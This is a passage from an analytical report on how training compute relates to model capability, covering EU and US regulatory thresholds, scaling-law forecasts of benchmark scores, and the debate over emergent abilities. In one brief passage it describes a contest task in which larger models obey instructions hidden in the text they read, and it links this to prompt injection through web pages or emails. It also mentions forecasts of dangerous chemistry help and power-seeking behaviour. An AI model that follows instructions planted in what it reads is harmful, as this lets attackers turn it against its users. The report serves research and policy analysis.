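Some developers go much further. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. The compute-optimal model for the same 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP would have about 33 billion parameters. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.27 for the small model and 2.02 for the large one. It also implies that a compute-optimal run could reach 2.27 with about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the compute. The exact ratio is doubtful because DeepMind's experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, but training compute clearly overstates the capability of a small model trained on so much data. Its developer used the extra training compute to get a model that takes less compute to run.

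The scaling laws that link compute to loss describe models with the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. Developers of many commercial models deliberately choose a different split, which weakens that link. A regulator who knows only the compute knows roughly the lowest loss that a developer could have reached with given methods and data, but the actual loss may be higher.

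### The change of unit in governance

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could enforce rules on large training runs by inspecting the chips. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, and inspectors would later compare these records with the developer's account of the training. Shavit lists several properties that a rule could use, including total training compute, the content of the data and benchmark scores, but does not name parameter count.

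Inspectors have a practical reason to prefer compute to parameter count. A large training run occupies many specialised chips for weeks or months, and the amount of compute determines how many of those chips an inspector must sample. Parameter count is a poor guide to that number. Shavit estimates that training Chinchilla would take a single Nvidia H100 chip 6,670 days at full speed, while training GPT-3, which has two and a half times as many parameters, would take 3,640 days.

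Shavit uses Hoffmann and colleagues mainly as a source of numbers. From their projections he takes the compute needed to train optimal models with 280 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. The smallest would need about 10^25 FLOP, and he calculates that about 232 inspectors could detect such a training run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90 percent probability. But for the claim that compute indicates capability, he cites Kaplan and colleagues and Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that use more computation do best in the long run. An appendix cites Hoffmann and colleagues for the related point that recent advances had come from larger models or more data, both of which take more compute.

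American policy kept a parameter test alongside its compute threshold for reporting, which was 10^26 operations. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" in part as one that "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to be trained on broad data, be applicable in many contexts, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives no exact number of parameters and cites no research.

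Gopher and Chinchilla would both have met the size test, but a small model trained on a great deal of data would not. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's compute, and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives both that model and GPT-3 a loss of 2.01. The definition would have excluded the 8-billion-parameter model however dangerous it proved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

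The European Union replaced a parameter count with a compute figure more directly. Recital 98 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says that models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data should count as general. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, even if their models are well below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission turned the recital into an indicative criterion based on compute, under which a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

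The Commission explains that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure, so one threshold can replace two. This reasoning fits Chinchilla well, but it follows from the 6ND rule alone, for which the guidelines cite the 2020 paper. The passage that sets the criterion cites no scaling paper. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, and says it will keep looking for alternatives.

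At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with a billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than an eight-hundredth of the Commission's criterion of 10^23. To reach the criterion, a model of that size needs about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. The Commission instead based its figure on what developers do. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts analysed eight reference models, the smallest with about 600 million parameters. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several models below 10^23 were research projects by universities and non-profits, and so did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

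Switching from parameters to compute also changes which models the rules cover. One of the Commission's example models has 600 million parameters, below the recital's threshold of one billion, but exceeds the compute criterion. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the compute criterion, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The larger model is probably better, since the corrected Chinchilla formula gives it a loss of about 2.10, compared with 2.27 for the smaller one.

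Under the guidelines, a model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and a model below that threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 FLOP level and another 126 that might reach it.

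## From lower loss to better task performance

A fall in loss does not improve every task equally. Chinchilla's loss was slightly lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU but the same on PIQA. Predicting a model's loss is therefore not enough to predict what it can do.

Part of the reason is that few of the tokens in the average depend on any particular skill. Suppose that only one token in a thousand requires arithmetic. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the probability it gives to the correct figure rises from under 1 percent to 37 percent, but its average loss across all tokens falls by only 0.004. That is less than the usual difference between repeated runs of the same model, so nobody could detect the improvement from the average loss.

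A model's loss can also fall for a long time before its test score changes. Loss improves with every increase in the probability of the right token, but the model gets a mark on a multiple-choice question only if it rates the right option above all the others, and on a programming question only if the whole program works.

### Forecasting a score in two steps

Developers usually forecast a test score in two steps. They first fit a curve that predicts loss from compute, often using the loss on the test's correct answers instead of on general text. They then fit a second curve that predicts the score from that loss. The second curve is usually S-shaped. As the loss falls, the score stays near the level of random guessing at first, then climbs, and finally levels off near the top.

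For an invented example, take a test with four options per question, on which guessing scores 25 percent. A laboratory trains three small models and finds that the loss on the correct answers falls by 0.15 with each tenfold increase in compute. It extends that line to larger budgets and converts loss to score with this curve:

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 0.75)))

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on correct answers | Score |
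|---|---|---|
| 10^20 (measured) | 1.20 | 26% |
| 10^21 (measured) | 1.05 | 29% |
| 10^22 (measured) | 0.90 | 39% |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 0.75 | 63% |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 0.60 | 86% |
| 10^25 (forecast) | 0.45 | 96% |

The loss falls by the same amount in every row, but the gain in score varies from 3 points to 24. Mistakes in the first step affect the score most in the middle of the curve. If the loss at 10^23 FLOP turns out to be 0.80 instead of 0.75, the score is 53 percent instead of 63. The same mistake at 10^20 FLOP changes the score by less than half a point.

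The second step is more fragile, because the small models show only the bottom of the S. The laboratory could also have chosen a curve that levels off at 70 percent:

score = 25% + 45% / (1 + e^(10.54 × (loss − 0.822)))

This second curve matches all three measured scores to within about 0.2 points, but it gives 66 percent at 10^24 FLOP, 20 points below the first curve. The laboratory has almost no way to choose between the two curves using the small models' scores.

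### Three successful forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes separate forecasts of GPT-4's loss and programming ability. Shortly after the main training run began, OpenAI predicted the loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

For programming, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. It skipped the loss and fitted a power law directly from compute to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed:

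−average of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

The models in this fit were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method needs problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, so the forecast left out the hardest problems, where a larger model is most likely to show a new ability. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

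Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these small models, and the forecast was only slightly too low. But for the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, some of which had been trained with more compute, so it did not have to estimate the upper part of the curve from small models alone. ARC Challenge was also nearly solved by then, since GPT-4 had scored 96.3 percent on it, and near the top of an S-curve a moderate error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted score.

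Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested the method more systematically. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and related the average error rate over 17 tasks to the loss:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

Here ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. The team used six training runs to predict how a model with 6.9 billion parameters would perform after training on 138 billion tokens. Together, the six runs used a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage. The other two are science tests.

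| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

If the actual error rate were 30 percent, a relative error of 80 percent would mean a forecast of either 54 or 6 percent. But forecasts of the average error rate from the same runs were almost exact.

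Average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks are each off by about 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average is off by about 2.4 points. Real errors are partly shared, so they cancel less completely. Tasks also start to improve at different amounts of compute, so their average rises more gradually than any one of them.

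Even average task performance was harder to predict than loss. Gadre and colleagues could predict the loss of a large run from experiments with 1/300 of its compute. But when they left the largest model out of the fit for task performance, the error in predicting the RedPajama average rose from 0.05 percent to 10.64 percent. They also kept only those of their 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 points. This was a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it excluded tasks that models of that size can't do.

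### Irregular trends on single tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. As loss fell, performance on 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to support a forecast. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

The 39 percent figure may not hold under other definitions of a regular trend or for larger models. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a clean S-curve could count as irregular. Their models were also small. The largest run took about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold, and larger models might show a trend on tasks where these performed no better than chance. But a regulator trying to predict what future models can do has the same problem at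 a larger scale, because current models only partly have the abilities of most concern.

Trends also changed with the details of the experiment. On Commonsense QA, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, although both trained models on the same collection of text. The studies differed in other ways, such as the number of answer options. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when researchers measured loss on web text, but slower when they measured loss on computer code.

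In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how this irregularity arises in multiple-choice tests. They used five model families, each a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results correlated with training compute. They first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between this measure and compute was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions.

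In the next stage, the researchers divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the options, and the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40 percent. That share fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.6. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so the score cannot be predicted from that loss alone.

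More compute doesn't remove the difficulty, because as models grow, they learn what kind of answer a question calls for, and plausible wrong options tend to gain probability along with the right one. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong answer 0.01, while a large one gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 1.2, but the large model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

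### Tasks that get worse with scale

On some tasks, even the direction of the trend is hard to forecast. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers tested the entries on models from several companies, trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99.

Many of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, but larger models more often correct it. Another defines π as 462 and includes a question that depends on the new value. In both cases, the larger models' firmer grasp of what text normally looks like interfered with following the instruction. Other tasks contain an easier problem that the model could mistake for the real one, or worked examples that are correct but misleading. In Hindsight Neglect,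 for example, the model has to judge whether a bet was wise. The wise bets win in all the examples, but in the final question a wise bet loses or an unwise one wins.

Some of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tasks on which performance fell from small to mid-sized models, then rose again with Google's largest PaLM model. Performance also recovered with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which OpenAI gives as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. On one contest task, performance instead improved with scale and then declined. The prompt in that task tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and the text contains one. The decline matters for security because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that a model reads.

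The contest shows that such tasks exist, but it can't show how common they are, because entrants were looking for them. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough estimate for ordinary benchmarks. Models with at most 10 billion parameters did consistently better than models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems, or 7.7 percent. On those problems the small models averaged 66 percent and the large ones 42 percent, but the size of that gap means little, since the researchers picked the problems on which small models won. The 7.7 percent share is more useful. It is too small to change how models rank on a broad average, but it still matters to someone who cares about one of those problems.

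### Comparing models from different developers

The forecasts by OpenAI, Meta and Gadre and colleagues each cover models that one team trained with one method, but a regulator has to compare models from many developers. In 2024 David Owen used public models from several families to fit curves relating compute to benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, note that this approach is difficult because some families get much more capability than others from the same compute.

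Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They looked for a few underlying dimensions that could account for the scores. The first, a weighted average of all the test scores, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation among models. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming brought the figure to about 97 percent.

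Within a family, the first dimension rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, and compute explained more than 90 percent of its variation. In simplified form:

capability = a + b × log(compute)

The constants a and b differ between model families, so two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce models that differ in capability. A regulator who doesn't know the constants can't tell which model is more capable.

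The team also used weaker models to forecast how stronger ones would perform. On four tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, forecasts based on the underlying dimensions were good, and those based on compute alone were much worse. The team used weaker models' benchmark scores to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming skill was especially important in that forecast.

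These results seem to conflict with those of Lourie, Hu and Cho, since three dimensions could hardly explain nearly all the variation in scores if most tasks behaved erratically. But several of the tests Ruan and colleagues analysed are averages (MMLU alone covers 57 subjects), so much of the irregularity had already cancelled out within each test. Their forecasts also started from the measured scores of other models, which contain far more information than a compute figure.

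Loss is also a less reliable guide to ability when comparing models from different developers. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design and tokenizer. This includes abilities that nobody could have forecast. It is good evidence that loss and ability are closely connected, but companies train on different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Post-training widens the differences further, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can greatly change task performance without any change in pretraining compute.

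### Better forecasts of single tasks

Researchers have since become better at forecasting single benchmarks, at least under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and dropped the intermediate loss altogether, because mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. Their law goes straight from compute to the score Q, adjusted for guessing:

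−log Q = A / C^α

If ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, successive tenfold increases raise a model's score from 6 percent to 25, 50, 71 and 84 percent. The formula produces this S-shaped curve with only two constants. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Over 12 benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 points on the mathematics test GSM8K.

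This is far better than the single-task forecasts of Gadre and colleagues, and it shows that some of the earlier failures came from the method. The conditions were also easier. The team trained 130 models, kept the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for this test, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. The largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the European threshold is about 250 times higher. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on the benchmark in question, forecasts of the pass rate were useful if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target model's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

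*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of fixed formulas, training it to forecast scores from the records of many public models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-curves. Its inputs are a model's earlier scores on the task and its losses on individual tokens, which a developer has but a regulator who has been told only the total compute does not.

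### Forecasting dangerous abilities

The benchmarks in these studies test school science, common sense, mathematics and general programming, and the results may not carry over to an ability such as helping to make a chemical weapon. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, also contrasts predictable total loss with unpredictable individual abilities, and describes attempts to forecast particular behaviours directly. In one method, researchers fine-tune small models on a task with varying amounts of data and measure how much sooner the ability appears. They can then predict whether models trained with up to four times the compute will have it. A fourfold increase is less than a year's growth at the pace of 2018 to 2024. The review also mentions forecasts of help with dangerous chemical synthesis and of power-seeking actions.

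*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examines models trained on chemical data instead of ordinary text. Their loss fell steadily as the researchers added parameters and data, but loss alone did not predict performance on some chemistry tasks. The largest model had only 204 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about general chatbots. It does show that the gap between loss and ability also appears outside exam questions.

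*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to forecast how much a model would increase a person's ability to do harm, using a weighted sum of public benchmark scores. Each danger would have its own benchmarks, which might include graduate-level exams for biology, and tests of programming and of writing code that exploits software flaws for hacking. The forecasts are still only planned and the benchmarks are only suggestions, but using different benchmarks for each danger fits the evidence that a single measure of capability isn't enough to assess every danger.

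Compute therefore predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well, especially among models from one developer, but it predicts any one ability much less accurately. Accurate averages are of little use for a law concerned with a few specific dangers. If a regulator overestimates a model's skill at hacking and underestimates its skill in biology, the two errors cancel in the average, but the regulator has still underestimated the biological danger.

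Dangerous skills such as hacking probably rise with general capability, as agent performance did in Ruan and colleagues' study. The more closely they follow it, the fewer dangerous models a threshold will miss. Suppose a law covers the tenth of models with the highest general capability, and that general capability and hacking skill both follow a bell curve. The law would cover about 69 percent of the models in the top tenth for hacking if the correlation between the two were 0.9, and about 47 percent if it were 0.7. These correlations are invented, and a real threshold would miss more because compute is an imperfect guide to general capability.

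With the correlation of 0.7, lowering the threshold to cover the top fifth of models instead of the top tenth would again catch about 69 percent of the models that are best at hacking, but about two thirds of the covered models would not be among the best.

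## Emergent abilities and the dispute over whether they are real

Forecasts from small models are least reliable for tasks those models can't do at all. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of such tasks that larger models can do. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some point and then climbs well above it.

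Some writers on AI governance took this as a sign that dangerous abilities could appear without warning. The following year, three Stanford researchers argued that many of the reported jumps came from how people had scored the tests.

### Abilities and the compute at which they appeared

Wei and colleagues mostly reviewed published results and noted the smallest model that clearly beat guessing on each test. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples and the model had to answer a new question without further training.

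| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

On a similar arithmetic test, Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP, over four times as much as GPT-3. On MMLU, models with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla could beat guessing on it, even at its largest size. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is four times the highest figure in the table.

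These figures apply to particular models, and Wei and colleagues expected better methods to lower them. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute scored above chance. Better training data may be the reason. Wide spacing between model sizes can also make a gradual rise look like a jump. OpenAI trained GPT-3 at 13 and 175 billion parameters but at no size in between, which leaves a thirteenfold gap in compute.

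A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 emergent abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) objects that a list of capabilities is not evidence of emergent intelligence, since a calculator is also very capable at arithmetic. This objection matters less to regulators, because a model that can write working attack code is dangerous whether or not it counts as intelligent.

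### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo base their objection on the fact that many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected mistakes in ten tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
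|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of mistakes falls steadily, but the score for whole answers stays at 3 percent or less in the first three rows and then rises sharply. The early progress may not show up at all on a small test. A model that gets each token right 60 percent of the time has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which would make it look no better than a model that had learned nothing.

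The chance of getting every token of an n-token answer right is roughly e^(−n × loss), where the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens. If that loss falls smoothly with compute, this chance must also rise smoothly, however steep the curve looks. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, though Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they aren't really.

The formula explains the flat start better than a very fast rise. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.8 to 0.9 roughly halves the loss, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss to about a tenth. Under a power law, the second improvement takes far more compute. If a score climbs from almost nothing to almost perfect within one order of magnitude of compute, the loss on that task must be falling unusually fast.

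### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the answers that GPT-3 models of different sizes gave when multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on problems with longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted the tokens that had to be added, deleted or changed to correct each answer, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

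They then looked at the jumps that others had reported on BIG-bench. The jumps appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules, and two rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Exact string match gives credit only if the output is identical to the reference answer, and multiple choice grade marks answers to multiple-choice questions as right or wrong. When the team rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answers, the jumps disappeared.

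The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks used those two scoring rules. If most tasks did, most jumps would appear under them even if scoring didn't cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other rules showed no jumps. They also warn that about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations, a few of which will look like jumps by chance.

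In the last test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A family of small networks got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits as the networks grew. When they gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right, an "emergent" ability appeared.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some of the claimed abilities seem to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers, went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The evidence better supports the paper's more cautious claim, because the team could not run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla and had to rely on published scores.

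### Why a jump in the score can still matter

People often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token in ten may not run, and an attack on a computer network can fail because of a single bad step. In the ten-token example, a user would see success rise from 11 to 90 percent and be right to call that a new ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this reply in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, and add that the measure people care about in policy may itself be all-or-nothing.

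This reply does not refute the 2023 calculation, because the two sides are partly answering different questions: whether the ability changes abruptly, whether anyone could have forecast the change from weaker models, and whether anyone did. The answers can differ. For example, water freezes abruptly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when it will happen. A gradual change can still surprise everyone if nobody measures it.

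### Whether the underlying change is abrupt

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the best evidence that smoother scoring doesn't remove every threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested saved copies on 12 benchmarks during training. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

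The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold stayed in the same place. The Brier score, on which lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but not because the models knew more. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option a quarter gets 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA reflect the same effect, and that only the largest LaMDA model was beating chance.

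Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve of scores against loss. Scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so a model just past the threshold was only slightly better than one just before it. They propose defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Loss also predicted scores better than compute did. When they plotted scores against compute, the three models followed different curves on most tasks. The 2.2 threshold doesn't carry over to other companies' models, because it depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

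Later research has looked at differences between training runs. Developers usually train only one model at each size, so they can't tell how much of the result is due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

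When a developer trains only one model at each size, a gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a jump. Suppose the chance is 20 percent at the smallest size, 50 percent at the next and 80 percent at the largest. The developer then has a 64 percent chance of seeing a clean jump from failure to success at the second or third size. Another developer using different random seeds might see the jump at a different size.

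Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they measured loss instead of accuracy, which counts against the view that better scoring would smooth out every sudden jump in ability. Their results also undermine the idea that an ability appears at a certain model size, since some models had it at sizes well below those at which most did. However, models with fewer than three layers never learned the general method. The evidence from real language models is weaker. The team reset the last part of a model with 500 million parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that included MMLU questions. The runs again formed two groups, but the main difference between them was whether the model had learned to give its answer in the required format.

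Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. Transformers predict the next token using attention, a mechanism that weights earlier tokens by their relevance. The team tested public models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned to do this at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. When a model did learn, the probability it gave to the right token rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

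At the same moment, several parts of the network began to attend to the relevant tokens. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers took the attention patterns from just after the jump and inserted them into the copy from just before it, which restored most of the missing performance. For these simple skills, the change within one training run is abrupt, even on a continuous measure. Across sizes, however, larger models learned the skill earlier and more often, which is the same kind of gradual trend that Zhao and colleagues found.

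*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

### Whether a jump can be forecast

Snell and colleagues treated forecasting as a separate problem, and tried to find the point at which a task would begin to improve using only models that were still guessing. They describe the score with a line that is flat at first and then bends upward:

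score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on more examples of the task moves the bend further towards weaker models, and the team fitted a curve to this shift:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Extending this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gives the point at which an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, should begin to improve.

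The researchers fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. On MMLU, the method worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the bend used. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA, a test of grammar, and only 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. To predict at 10^25 FLOP what will appear at 10^26, the method would have to work with ten times less compute.

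An error of 0.1 in loss also matters more at larger scales. Under the original Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes about five times the compute starting from 10^22 FLOP, but several hundred times starting from 10^25. A forecast at the frontier could be just as accurate in loss and still be almost useless for predicting when the ability will appear. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

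Another approach is to measure very low success rates instead of treating them as zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that measures success rates finely enough for researchers to predict from small models how likely a larger one is to solve a given problem. This suits the cases Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had in mind, where small models are improving but an ordinary test is too coarse to show it. It helps less if the small models have no trace of the ability.

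Even an abrupt change can have a detectable early sign. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and tracked when each formed a component that attends to the previous token, which a model needs before it can learn to continue repeated patterns. These times predicted the order in which the runs acquired the skill almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component typically formed about 15 percent of the training run before the skill appeared.

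In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not acquire the skill. A rule based on more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This kind of forecast requires knowing how the ability works inside the model, which nobody knows for an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

### Whether anyone did forecast it

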